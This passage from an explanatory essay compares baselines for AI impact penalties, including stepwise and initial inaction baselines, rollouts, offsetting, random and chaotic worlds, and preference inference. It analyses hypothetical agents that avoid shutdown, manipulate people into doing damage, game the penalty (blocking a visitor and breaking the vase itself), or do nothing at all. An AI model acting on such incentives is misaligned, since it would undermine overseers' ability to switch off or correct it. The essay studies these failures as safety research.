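Here f is the truncated or absolute difference, and wₓ is the weight of x, such as 1/|S| for relative reachability. The γ in this formula discounts later steps of the rollout, separately from any discount on reachability. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights of all the steps add up to 1. In a world without randomness, the agent doesn't have to simulate forever, because the sum satisfies

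RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) Vₓ(s) + γ RVₓ(I(s))

For the dropped vase, the rollout from the actual state contains a whole vase at k = 0, 1 and 2, and a broken one from k = 3 onward. In the rollout from the baseline, the robot never lets go, so the vase stays whole. The two rollouts differ by L from k = 3 onward, and those steps have a total weight of

(1 − γ)(γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ + …) = γ³

With γ = 0.9, the robot incurs a penalty of 0.729L, multiplied by β, at the moment it lets go. The table shows what happens next:

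| What the robot does | No rollouts | Rollouts, truncated | Rollouts, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets go of the vase | 0 | 0.729L | 0.729L |
| Then lets it fall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Or catches it at the next step | 0 | 0 | 0.81L |

Catching the vase does not reduce the robot's total penalty. The robot has already incurred the penalty for breaking it, and the new comparison starts from a vase in midair. Under the absolute version, the catch adds another penalty because the robot prevents something that would happen by default. This penalty is larger than the one for the drop because the vase is one step closer to the floor.

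With the initial inaction baseline, the robot would have a good reason to catch the vase. In the comparison world it never let go, so once the vase breaks, the robot incurs a penalty of L at every remaining step. If 17 steps remain, the total is 17L, and catching the vase reduces this to 0. Because the penalties differ in scale between the two baselines, a designer can't reuse one baseline's β for the other.

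Discounting also reduces the penalty for slow damage. If the vase took 50 steps to break, the penalty for dropping it would be about 0.005L. Turner and colleagues avoid the discount by comparing the two rollouts at a single later step, step 9 in most of their tests. This is simpler but ignores anything that happens after that step. They report that rollout length made no difference as long as the rollout covered the relevant event, which is easy to arrange in an episode of 20 steps. Naiff and Goel list the need for a long enough window as one of the baseline's two main problems.

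Lindner and colleagues criticize the assumption that the agent does nothing after its current action. An agent that jumps, for example, can't prepare for its landing in the rollout, so the penalty may include a fall the agent would have avoided. They suggest rollouts could follow the agent's own policy instead.

### The open door and the red light

Even an accurate rollout doesn't solve this problem. Krakovna and colleagues show this with an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door, which takes one extra step.

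With γ = 0.9 and the vase due to break one step after the door opens, the agent incurs a penalty of 0.9L for opening the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the agent is outside, the wind will break the vase by default, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. Closing the door also adds no penalty under the truncated version, but it adds L under the absolute version. Leaving the door open saves a step, so the agent walks away and the vase breaks.

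With the initial inaction baseline, the comparison world is one where the agent is still at home, the door is closed and the vase is whole. The agent is therefore penalized for the broken vase if it leaves the door open, but not if it closes the door. Krakovna and colleagues did not test this experimentally, but the world is small enough to calculate the result directly.

Rollouts that follow the agent's own policy would help here. The agent would incur a penalty for opening the door only if its policy then left the door open, so that the simulated vase broke. But the agent would have to predict the results of all its future actions, not only of no-ops, and the penalty would change whenever its policy did.

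The car approaching a red light has the same structure. In Krakovna's version, posted under the name Vika, the car starts at point A and the agent earns a reward for reaching point B. After the agent accelerates, the car keeps moving by default, and in the rollout it hits a pedestrian. The agent therefore incurs the penalty as soon as it accelerates, even if it brakes later. Because the collision is the default outcome once the car is moving, driving on adds no penalty, while braking probably does. In the initial inaction baseline, the car is still at point A and the pedestrian crosses safely, so the agent has a reason to brake.

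In the comments, Stuart Armstrong argued that the example shows the need for a measure that accounts for what events mean, since a pedestrian's death is bad but a pigeon flying off the road doesn't matter. Vika replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo either effect, and that the deviation measure should then weigh the pedestrian more heavily, since a death removes more options. Vika's reply is right about the stepwise baseline, because when the agent does nothing, the actual state and the baseline are identical. There is then no difference to measure, however well the deviation measure reflects human values. In a separate comment, Armstrong objected that the stepwise penalty makes an agent time-inconsistent, so that it would give up reward to restrict its own later choices.

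Adam Shimi suggested comparing both possible next states with the current state, since a death is a bigger change from the present than braking. Turner liked this idea but thought it would lead to "pretty heavy shutdown avoidance incentives". An agent that is on now would incur a large penalty for letting anyone switch it off. The suggestion would also bring back the sushi problem, because the diner's meal changes the current state even if the agent does nothing.

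### When one no-op crashes the car

The winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash that hides spilled coffee, is a bigger problem for the stepwise baseline than for the initial inaction baseline. If the trip began in a parking space, the initial inaction baseline contains a parked car with clean seats, so the spill counts. The stepwise baseline starts again from a moving car at every step, so its default is always a crash.

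Rollouts can make this worse. Suppose the road is gentle enough that the car crashes only after three no-ops, and let C be the deviation caused by the spill. Without rollouts, the penalty for the spill is C, because after a single no-op the agent could still steer and keep the car clean. With rollouts, the car has crashed in both rollouts from k = 3 onward, so the spill adds to the penalty only before then. With γ = 0.9, the penalty falls to (1 − γ³)C, or 0.271C. If a single no-op crashes the car, the spill adds no penalty even without rollouts.

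The absolute version again penalizes the agent for staying on such a road. Without rollouts, if a working car differs from a wreck by 0.5, the agent incurs a total penalty of 100β for 200 steps of careful driving and no penalty for letting the car crash. The penalties add up because the agent is penalized once for each action and has to prevent the crash again at every step.

Turner suggested in the comments on Vika's post that designers could train a "dumber" policy and use it as the default in place of no-ops. This policy could represent what normally happens, and the penalty would then apply to what the agent does differently. If the default were a dull driver that stays in its lane, the penalty would again count spilled coffee.

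### Keeping the good kind of undoing

In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline were among the best-performing combinations in their gridworlds. None of those gridworlds contained a delayed effect that the agent should undo. A year later, after working through the door example, Krakovna and colleagues recommended returning to the initial inaction baseline.

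They argue that undoing an effect can be good or bad, depending on how the effect relates to the task. The agent should close the door after opening it, because opening it is only a means of getting to the store. But it should not put the vase back on the belt, because keeping the vase off the belt is the purpose of the rescue. The initial inaction baseline encourages both kinds of undoing, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither.

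Krakovna and colleagues propose using the task reward to make the distinction. The designer rewards the agent at every step at which the vase is intact, rather than once for taking it off the belt. Suppose keeping the vase has a deviation of 0.2 per step and β is 10. The penalty is then 2 points per step, so any reward above 2 points per step gives the agent a reason to leave the vase where it is. The agent gets no such reward for leaving the door open, so it still has a reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues think this is fair to ask of designers because, although nobody can list everything an agent should not do, a designer should be able to say what counts as a finished task.

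Lindner and colleagues have three objections. One is that a finished task can have side effects of its own, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore them. In the vase example, a reward of 3 points per step leaves 1 point after the penalty for keeping the vase, so the agent would do further damage, up to a deviation of 0.1 per step, if that were necessary to keep the vase. At 10 points per step, it would accept a further deviation of up to 0.8. The designer could set the reward just above 2 points, but would have to know the deviation in advance.

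They also object that many tasks never reach a finished state. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to its output. The plant never finishes producing, so the designer has no set of completed states to reward.

Their remaining objection is that rewarding a robot at every step gives it an incentive to avoid shutdown. If someone switches it off after it has rescued the vase, it loses all the later rewards, whereas a robot given a one-time reward for the rescue loses nothing. This may be the most serious objection, since researchers also want impact penalties to make agents accept shutdown. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the offsetting problem is unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline.

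If the designer can't reward every completed state, Vika suggests restarting the initial inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. When the agent takes the vase off the belt, the comparison world restarts with the vase already safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. The agent that goes to the store earns nothing until it arrives, so the comparison world still contains a closed door and a whole vase. The designer has to continue the no-ops from the restart point, because comparing with the rewarded state itself would be a starting-state baseline and bring back interference.

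This works only if rewards are rare and come from real progress on the task. If the agent earned a reward at every step, the baseline would restart at every step and become the stepwise baseline. The method also needs rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. Without them, an agent could drop a vase just before earning a reward and avoid the penalty, because the vase would already be falling in the new baseline. The rollout adds the penalty for the drop, but after the restart the agent again has no reason to catch the vase.

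Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the agent plans a whole policy for a limited number of steps and compares the result with doing nothing over the same period. An agent with a ten-step window would have a reason to close the door behind it. But it might also put a rescued vase back within those ten steps, and it would miss any damage that appeared later. Naiff and Goel think this may be acceptable, because some short-term undoing is useful and even the unwanted kind may do little harm.

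Lindner and colleagues would prefer a baseline that identifies the consequences of the task directly. With a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others, the agent could find everything that follows from reaching its goal and leave those things alone. The vase staying intact is a consequence of taking it off the belt, while the front door staying open is not a consequence of being at the store. This handles both examples, but it requires a causal graph of the environment, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend it to tasks without a goal state.

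### The comparison in recent papers

Researchers still use the single-step comparison. Tong and colleagues use it without rollouts in their vat experiments. They lose nothing by leaving rollouts out, because a vat breaks in the same step that the agent smashes it. In a world with falling vases, the same method would have the gap described above.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) likewise compares each action with a default action in the same state, such as a no-op. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes the rate at which an action does harm compared with a reference action, which the designer fixes in advance or takes from a baseline policy. One of its examples is surgery on early-stage patients, which can leave them worse off than a less invasive treatment would. Complications may take a long time to appear, so whether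 the penalty includes them depends on how long after surgery the outcome is measured.

A more theoretical paper arrives at the initial inaction baseline instead. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model an agent that doesn't yet know its true goal and has a probability p of learning it at each step. They prove that the agent acts optimally before it learns the goal if it maximizes, with suitable discounting,

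R̄(sᵢ) − (p/(1 − p)) · E[V(nᵢ) − V(sᵢ)]

Here R̄ is the average reward over all the goals the agent might have, sᵢ is the actual state after i steps, and nᵢ is the state after i no-ops from the start. V is the most reward the agent could get starting from a state once it knew its goal, and E averages over the possible goals.

This doesn't remove the interference incentive, although it looks like an impact penalty with an initial inaction baseline. The agent can't influence V(nᵢ), so that term has no effect on its choices. The remaining term rewards the agent for being able to pursue future goals, which gives it a reason to take the sushi. The penalties that do remove the incentive use a truncated or absolute difference, so the agent gets no extra reward for options it would not have had by default.

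The table compares the baselines in worlds without randomness, using the absolute version of relative reachability. "Door" refers to closing the front door on the way to the store, and "vase" refers to putting a rescued vase back on the belt.

| Baseline | Interference incentive | Delayed effects of the agent's actions | Offsetting | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | Count at every step after they occur | Reason to close the door, but not to put the vase back | The starting state |
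| Initial inaction | No | Count at every step after they occur, unless they would have happened anyway | Reason to close the door and to put the vase back | The starting state, the number of steps so far and a model of repeated no-ops |
| Stepwise inaction without rollouts | No | Missed if the agent could still have prevented them | No reason to do either | The result of one no-op from the previous state, which the agent can learn by experience |
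| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | No | Count once, in advance, with no credit for preventing them later | No reason to do either | A model of repeated no-ops from every state the agent visits |

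## When the world's own course is random or chaotic

The proof that no policy can beat doing nothing applies only to worlds without randomness. With randomness, the simulated run can differ from the real one even when the agent does nothing in both, and the agent is then penalized for the difference.

### The visitor and the vase

In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent whose baseline policy is to stay in one place in a room with a vase. A visitor walks in and, 10% of the time, knocks the vase over. The agent should not interfere with the visitor in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%.

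To illustrate the problem with numbers, let the deviation be 1 if the vase is broken in one world and whole in the other, and 0 if the two worlds match. Suppose the designer simulates the inaction baseline with its own, independent chance events. If the agent leaves the visitor alone, the vase breaks with probability 0.1 in each world, and the expected deviation is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

If the agent blocks the visitor, the real vase always survives. The real and simulated worlds then differ only when the simulated visitor knocks the vase over, so the expected deviation is 0.10. Blocking lowers the expected penalty by 0.08β, so the agent again has an incentive to interfere, even though the same baseline removed that incentive in the sushi restaurant.

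Penalizing only losses still gives the agent a reason to block the visitor. A loss occurs when the real vase breaks and the simulated one doesn't. The probability of a loss is 0.09 if the agent leaves the visitor alone and 0 if it blocks the visitor.

When the penalty counts every difference, the agent gains by making the more likely outcome certain, even if that means breaking the vase. If a very clumsy visitor broke it 90% of the time, leaving the visitor alone would again give a penalty of 0.18, but smashing the vase in advance would give 0.10.

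The reward for future tasks has the same weakness, because chance events happen separately in the actual agent's world and the reference agent's world. Suppose a future task needs an unbroken vase and there is no discounting. The agent can earn the reward only if the vase survives in both worlds. The probability of that is 0.81 if the agent leaves the visitor alone and 0.90 if it blocks the visitor.

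### Holding the random seed fixed

If both worlds share the same chance events, a visitor who would knock over the vase in one would also do so in the other. Leaving the visitor alone then gives a deviation of 0, and blocking still gives 0.10. Krakovna and colleagues want this kind of comparison, which uses what this particular visitor was going to do instead of an average over all possible visits.

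One suggested refinement to the definition of an interference incentive is to hold the random seed fixed. A seed is the number from which a simulator generates all its chance events, so reusing a seed repeats the same events. Under the refined definition, there is an interference incentive if the baseline policy of doing nothing is not optimal for every seed, even if it is optimal on average. Fixing the seed removes all randomness from the world, so the earlier proof applies to each seed separately.

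A real visitor's behavior can't be replayed from a random seed, so if the agent blocks the door, nobody can find out what would have happened to the vase. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to implement the refined definition outside simulated environments, and they leave the random case to future work. Even in a simulator, using the same seed may not be enough. Many simulators use up their random numbers in order, so if the agent's action causes one extra draw, every later event gets a different number, and the runs with and without the action no longer have the same chance events.

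### Comparing only the probabilities

The penalty that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed doesn't need a seed, because it compares the probability of each outcome with and without the AI. If the agent leaves the visitor alone, the vase breaks with probability 0.1 either way, so the penalty is 0. If the agent blocks the visitor, the probability falls from 0.1 to 0, so the penalty is 0.1. Lindner and colleagues recommended this approach as a research direction in 2021 and knew of no one who had implemented it.

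It has a serious flaw, though. An agent could block the visitor and then break the vase itself 10% of the time. The probability of a broken vase is still 0.1, so the agent has no measured impact. The table gives the expected deviation for each method:

| Comparison | Leave the visitor alone | Block the visitor | Block the visitor and break the vase 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent simulation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
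| Same chance events | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Probabilities only | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

An agent with an errand could treat the 10% as an allowance, keeping visitors out and breaking the vase itself on the one day in ten when the vase is most in its way. The original test for interference incentives would not detect this, because no policy scores better than doing nothing.

A more detailed description of the world makes the trick harder. If the description also records whether the visitor came in, blocking the door counts as an impact. The agent would then have to let the visitor in, catch the vase whenever it fell, and break it at other times with the right probability. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on this effect. They expect each added variable to make the penalty harder for an AI to get around, because the AI has to satisfy all the constraints at once.

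### Inferring what the visitor would have done

Researchers in causal inference have methods for estimating what would have happened under the same chance events. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, wanted to know whether a patient who died might have lived under a different treatment policy. They use a structural causal model, which treats each outcome as a fixed function of the situation, the action and a hidden chance variable. The method has three steps:

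1. Infer from what happened which values the chance variable could have had.
2. Replace the action with a different one.
3. Run the model again with the inferred values.

For an impact penalty, the replacement action would be a no-op. If the agent did nothing, the second step changes nothing, so the model reproduces what happened. The deviation is 0 whichever causal model the designer chose, so the method removes the interference incentive without further assumptions. If the agent blocked the door and learned nothing about the visitor, the estimate stays at 10% and the expected deviation is correctly 0.10.

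The choice of model matters when the designer wants to measure the agent's effect. Suppose the agent moves the vase to a lower shelf, where visitors also break it 10% of the time. Perhaps the same visitors would break it on either shelf, so moving it makes no difference and the deviation is 0. Or perhaps tall visitors hit the upper shelf and small children hit the lower one, and the deviation is 0.20. Observation can't show which model is right, because both give the same probability of breakage for each shelf, and nobody can see how the same visit would have gone with the vase on the other shelf.

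An assumption therefore has to settle the matter, and Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that such assumptions "cannot be tested by data". With two possible outcomes, a common choice is monotonicity, which says that if one action makes breakage at least as likely as another does, no vase would break under the second action but survive under the first. Under this assumption, the deviation for the two shelves is 0. The assumption is plausible, but the example of the tall visitors and the children violates it, and that example is an ordinary one.

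When there are more than two outcomes, Oberst and Sontag need a different assumption, which they call counterfactual stability. In their example, the action taken gives four outcomes probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and the alternative gives them probabilities of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. The second outcome occurred. One model with these probabilities implies that the alternative would have led to the third outcome, and another implies the fourth. Counterfactual stability rules out the third, because the alternative makes it less likely without changing the probability of the second.

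*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates the range of answers across all the causal models that fit. It still assumes monotonicity and stability, because without these assumptions the range tends to be very wide, sometimes from 0 to 1, and the uncertainty compounds over successive steps. The range also widens when the agent has learned the probabilities from limited data. A designer who used such a range in an impact penalty would have to pick a value from it. The highest value would discourage harmless actions such as moving the vase, and the lowest would miss some real damage.

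### Small actions and the weather

Sharing the chance events doesn't help when the world is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow into large ones. In *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (2025), Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues tested the three-step method on the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of moving air. They used it to infer how the system would have developed if one starting value had been 0.0001 higher. Even with the correct parameters, the inferred path diverged from the true one after about 500 steps. It diverged after about 300 steps with estimated parameters, and after about 10 with parameters drawn at random from the plausible range. The method stayed reliable for a growth model that isn't chaotic.

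In the same experiments, the method estimated the actual path accurately. So an agent's model could fit everything the agent observes and still be badly wrong about what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

Even a perfect simulation would leave a different problem, because the two worlds really do differ. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that everything an agent does or doesn't do affects all possible futures. A robot that walks across a room moves the air, which eventually changes the weather. Lindner and colleagues conclude that in such environments, a penalty with either inaction baseline will heavily penalize every action, so the agent's best choice is often to do nothing. They call this an inaction incentive.

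Lowering β gets the agent moving again, but may also let real damage through. Suppose an errand is worth 10 points and walking around the vase costs 1 point. Any movement at all changes the weather, which adds 0.5 to the deviation, and breaking the vase adds another 0.08. The agent's total reward is

0 if it does nothing

9 − 0.5β if it walks around the vase

10 − 0.58β if it breaks the vase

The agent walks around the vase only if β is between 12.5 and 18. A designer who starts at 100 and lowers β by 10 at a time would see the agent do nothing at 20 and break the vase at 10. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer could spend a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing, then skip the safe range in the next step. If the vase added 0.01 instead of 0.08, no value of β would work.

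Lindner and colleagues expect the inaction incentive to be stronger for agents that predict the consequences of their actions in detail. Making the agent worse at prediction is not a good remedy, because the agent also needs detailed predictions to avoid side effects. They add that the problem is less serious if the environment is sensitive only to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, since the agent can do its normal work without them.

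Chaos can also make a penalty too permissive. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, describes an impact measure that is at its maximum whatever the agent does. The penalty then can't influence the agent's choices, so an agent that changes the weather anyway has no reason not to send a hurricane somewhere useful to it. The article also describes an agent that builds a weather-control system during its first task so that its later actions won't disturb the weather.

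Such an agent would be suppressing a natural process on an enormous scale, but the formal test might not find an interference incentive. In a chaotic world without randomness, an agent with no task avoids any penalty by doing nothing, so it leaves the weather alone. It has a reason to control the weather only when a task requires it to act.

### Coarser descriptions of the world

Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to treat all possible worlds that agree on a chosen set of variables as the same, so the position of each air molecule no longer matters. The air pressure in Dhaka on a given day next year will still differ because of what the AI does, but the AI can't predict in which direction, so the probabilities it assigns to different pressures are about the same whether or not it acts.

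The order of the calculation matters, as Armstrong explains in an early post, *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*. Suppose a hurricane will hit one of 100 coasts, all equally likely, and any action by the AI changes which one. If the AI estimates each coast's probability of being hit with and without its action and then subtracts, it gets 0.01 − 0.01 = 0 for every coast. If it instead estimates the probability that the two worlds differ, it gets a number close to 1, even though it can't predict where the hurricane will go.

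Comparing probabilities therefore avoids penalizing the agent for changes in the weather, but it lets the agent break the vase 10% of the time. Sharing the chance events detects the broken vase but also penalizes the agent for every hurricane that moved.

The designer also has to choose the right level of detail for the impact measure. In *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods*, Daniel Filan imagines an AI that has to cool a data center. Cooling it normally and causing an ice age would rearrange the air molecules by the same amount, but a measure based on average movements in each region could tell the two apart. However, averages and totals can also hide harm. In another of Filan's cases, the AI steers hurricanes into industrial nations to cut their greenhouse gas emissions, without changing the total number of hurricanes. Separate probabilities for each coast would reveal this, because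 the chance of a hurricane on the targeted coast would rise from 0.01 to nearly 1.

Lindner and colleagues note that even a coarse description includes the weather. A commenter on Armstrong's post made a stronger objection, predicting that an AI with such a penalty would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out butterfly effects and keep the coarse variables on the path they would have taken without the AI.

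Armstrong and Levinstein's approach relies on the AI being unable to foresee chaotic effects. An objection on Arbital is that excusing unforeseeable effects might also let an AI release poison into the environment as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Including a variable for the total number of people poisoned would address this particular objection, because the AI could predict the total without knowing who the victims would be.

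Armstrong and Levinstein give an example that is harder to settle, in which an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who votes for Alice partly because of the apricots and so decides a very close election. They argue that this should count as low impact, because all sorts of minor effects could have swung the vote. Filan is less sure, because an AI that may decide many close calls could have a lot of influence over the world. A measure that compares probabilities would assign the breakfast a very large impact if the AI can predict the vote and none if it can't.

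Predictable changes to large objects are not always important either. Naiff and Goel retell an argument in which an AI realizes that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would be a trivial change in comparison, if change is measured by the mass displaced. They conclude that a coarse description can't come from physics alone and has to reflect what people care about. The designer then has to specify some human values, which a general penalty on change was supposed to make unnecessary.

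## Other ways to decide what would have happened anyway

An inaction baseline requires the designer to define what doing nothing means and to predict what would have happened in that case. Comparing each state with the state one step earlier requires neither. Adam Shimi suggested this comparison for the car approaching a pedestrian. It also gives an agent a reason to close the front door behind it, since the agent is penalized at the step when the wind breaks a vase, however long ago the agent opened the door.

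The comparison therefore misses few of the agent's own effects, but it brings back a milder version of the sushi problem. In the plate model, the diner's meal adds a deviation of 4/5 at one step and nothing afterward, so the agent avoids a penalty of 0.8β by taking the plate, compared with 14.4β under the starting-state baseline. The incentive no longer grows with the length of the episode.

Turner objected that such an agent would avoid shutdown. This puzzled Shimi, since an agent that lets itself be switched off seems to have the least impact. The earlier off-switch example shows why the penalty counts shutdown as a large impact. While the agent can still disable the switch, it can attain 250 points. If it lets people switch it off, it can attain none, and the loss adds up to a penalty of 250β. If it disables the switch, it can still attain the 250 points and incurs no penalty. Counting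 only losses doesn't help, because shutdown reduces the points the agent can attain.

### A competent default

Turner suggested replacing no-ops with a "dumber" trained policy, such as a dull driver that follows the winding road. The proof that no policy beats the baseline policy doesn't depend on the baseline consisting of no-ops, so in a world without randomness, an agent with no task gains nothing by departing from the dull driver either. The red light also stops being a problem, because the dull driver brakes, and running over the pedestrian becomes the deviation from the baseline.

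This baseline misses any damage that the default policy would also do. Suppose the default for the box-carrying robot was trained on the task reward alone and knocks over the vase on the shortest path. The new robot can then knock it over without a penalty. The designer therefore needs a default that is already safe, which is much of what the penalty was supposed to achieve. Building a safe default may still be an easier problem, since it can be slow and overly cautious, and people can test it in advance.

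A competent default also changes what counts as interference. If the baseline is the dull driver, an agent with no task has no reason to park, and the absolute version may penalize it for parking.

### What people expected

In an online discussion with Krakovna, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people don't usually judge each other's impact by comparing what someone did with doing nothing. If every other driver did nothing from this moment on, cars would crash and you would be stuck in a huge traffic jam. By the stepwise standard, other drivers therefore have an enormous impact on you just by continuing to drive. Shah proposed comparing what someone does with what people expected them to do. Under that comparison, ordinary driving has almost no impact, while a driver who falls asleep and causes an accident has a lot.

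Krakovna replied that the initial inaction baseline doesn't produce the traffic jam, because in that comparison the other driver never left the garage. Shah answered that an episode in reinforcement learning has an obvious start but a person's life doesn't. The roads in the comparison world would also always be empty, so you would constantly feel the impact of being unable to drive at 120 miles an hour.

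Krakovna objected that expectations are subjective and hard to elicit, and that sometimes there may be no fact about what a person expected. For example, people are often surprised by someone's behavior yet feel they should have seen it coming. Shah agreed that there was no clear way to put the idea into code, and had offered it as an account of what people mean by impact, not as a penalty.

The effect of a penalty based on people's expectations would depend largely on what those expectations cover. Nobody expects a robot on an errand to take a diner's sushi, so expectations about the robot's own behavior work like any other baseline policy and remove the incentive to interfere. The incentive returns if the penalty uses expectations about events, because a robot whose owner expects the vase to survive a visit has a reason to stop the clumsy visitor. In both cases the penalty leaves out harm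 that people have got used to, so a robot that has broken a vase every week for a year could break the next one without being penalized.

### Dividing responsibility among several agents

People also react to what an agent does, and an inaction baseline attributes their reactions to the agent. One commenter's example was an AI that develops a cure for cancer and then keeps it secret, because telling anyone would have the side effect of curing people. In 2018 Turner tried to fix this, as a remedy for clinginess, the tendency of a penalized agent to stop other people from having effects. The scheme takes the agent's actions one at a time:

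1. Simulate what follows if the agent carries out its plan up to and including this action and then does nothing.
2. Simulate the same thing without this action.
3. List the effects that appear only in the simulation with the action.
4. Penalize those that also occur, at the same time step, when the agent carries out the whole plan.

Suppose the robot pushes a vase across a table and a person then decides to break it. The initial inaction baseline penalizes the robot for the breakage, because nobody would have broken the vase if the robot had left it where it was. Turner's scheme treats the decision as the person's own, so the robot has no reason to stop them.

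The last step in the list also solves a problem with the stepwise baseline. A robot that drops a vase and catches it isn't penalized for breaking it, because the vase never breaks. The robot also can't easily avoid a penalty by causing damage before a disaster that is coming anyway. If an asteroid is about to hit, the robot avoids the penalty only if its damage affects the same objects as the asteroid, in the same way, at the same step.

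The scheme requires the agent to identify every other agent in its environment and predict their behavior perfectly. A more serious problem is that the robot can avoid the penalty by getting people to do damage for it, for example by threatening someone into breaking the vase. Turner thought this might be a fundamental trade-off. An agent held responsible for everyone's reactions has a reason to keep people from doing anything, but if it isn't held responsible for any of them, it has a reason to manipulate people.

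Krakovna wasn't convinced that penalizing reactions would lead an agent to immobilize people, since immobilizing them would also be a very large effect. She thought the agent might just avoid undue influence. Turner replied that it was unclear how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong reason to offset its own actions.

Turner guessed that a better scheme might involve something like the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. Researchers have since developed related tools for other purposes. In *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues measure the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents' responses. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses the Shapley value to divide that part among the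 agents. If a robot's rumor leads to a broken vase only when both the manager and the porter react to it, each accounts for half of the effect.

A designer could use such numbers to penalize the robot for effects it has by influencing people, perhaps with a smaller penalty than for its other effects. But the numbers wouldn't separate honest advice from a threat, since both influence a person and either can have a large effect. Someone would still have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and Turner had already suspected that no concise solution could avoid that judgment.

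### Inferring what people want from how they have arranged the world

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the starting state to infer what people care about. A robot arrives in a room where a person, Alice, has been acting for some time. If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of the room, Alice probably walked around it, so she probably cares about it.

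The method describes each state by a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that Alice's reward is θ · f(s), where θ holds a weight for each feature. For any θ, a model predicts how Alice would behave, usually choosing good actions but with some randomness. The robot then looks for the θ that makes the observed state s₀ most likely:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ), summed over every past that could have led to s₀

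It acts on a weighted sum of this inferred reward and the reward for its task.

In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues wrote of this method that "we would expect it to produce interference behavior in dynamic environments", because it uses the starting state as a baseline. But Shah and colleagues had tested it in a dynamic environment, where a toy train runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The method put no weight on the train's position, which changes all the time and doesn't help to explain s₀, so the robot left the train alone. An ordinary penalty on distance from the starting state made the robot break the train immediately, to keep it in the same place.

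The table compares the method with two penalties across the test worlds:

| Test | Distance from the starting state | Relative reachability with an inaction baseline | Inferring Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Moving toy train | Breaks it | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Apple trees and a basket, with no stated task | Does not harvest | Does not harvest | Harvests |
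| Train that needs a battery, which the task reward ignores | Lets it run down | Lets it run down | Supplies the battery |
| Vase that Alice would never have come near | Avoids it | Avoids it | Breaks it |

So the prediction was wrong for this test. The method treats the starting state as evidence of what Alice wants rather than as something to preserve. When Krakovna and colleagues discussed the method again in 2020, they dropped the objection about interference and said only that the method needs a set of state features.

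Their worry has some basis. The train had been moving the whole time Alice was there, but the sushi is a harder case because the event that matters hasn't happened yet. Shah and colleagues say that the inferred reward will usually favor keeping the state similar to s₀, and that the robot may infer bad rewards if it sees only part of a long plan. For example, a birthday cake might sit untouched on a table all afternoon because the party starts at six. A robot that arrives at five could conclude that Alice wants the cake left whole. The longer it assumes Alice has been in the room, the stronger that evidence looks. If cake-eating is one of its features, it might then take the cake away from the guests.

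The robot had no task, but it harvested the apples. With no-ops as the baseline policy, that is an interference incentive under the formal definition, even though Alice would be pleased. Shah and colleagues are unsure whether this behavior is desirable, because a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it.

The method also misses real damage. It put almost no weight on the vase that was far from any route Alice would have taken, so the robot walked through it. The robot avoided this vase when it was uncertain where Alice had started, because some possible starting points would have led her past the vase. More fundamentally, the method misses things that people value but didn't arrange. Nobody put the oxygen in the atmosphere, so the method would not infer that people want it there.

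In these experiments the robot knew exactly how its world worked, and the researchers wrote the features by hand. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) used learned features instead and trained models to simulate human actions backward in time. Their algorithm could reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator from a single state. This is progress in scaling the method, but copying a skill is a different problem from not interfering with other people.

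Vika suggested combining the two approaches by using what an agent learns from the arranged world to set the weights in the deviation measure. Losing states where a cat is alive could then count for more than losing states where a leaf is in place. This looks promising with the initial inaction baseline, because the proof against interference holds for any nonnegative weights. A wrong inference about the cake would make the penalty less sensible, but it would not give the robot a reason to take the cake.

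### When a person's tastes are what changes

A recommender system chooses items such as videos or songs for a user, whose tastes would change over time even without it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system trained for long-term engagement has an incentive to shift users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy. To penalize this, they need to know how users' tastes would have changed anyway.

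They call the user's initial tastes a "very crude" reference. A penalty based only on those tastes would reward a system for keeping them from changing. The system would keep giving pop to someone who was losing interest in it and discovering jazz. As in the sushi example, the system would be preventing something that would have happened anyway, in this case a change in the person's tastes.

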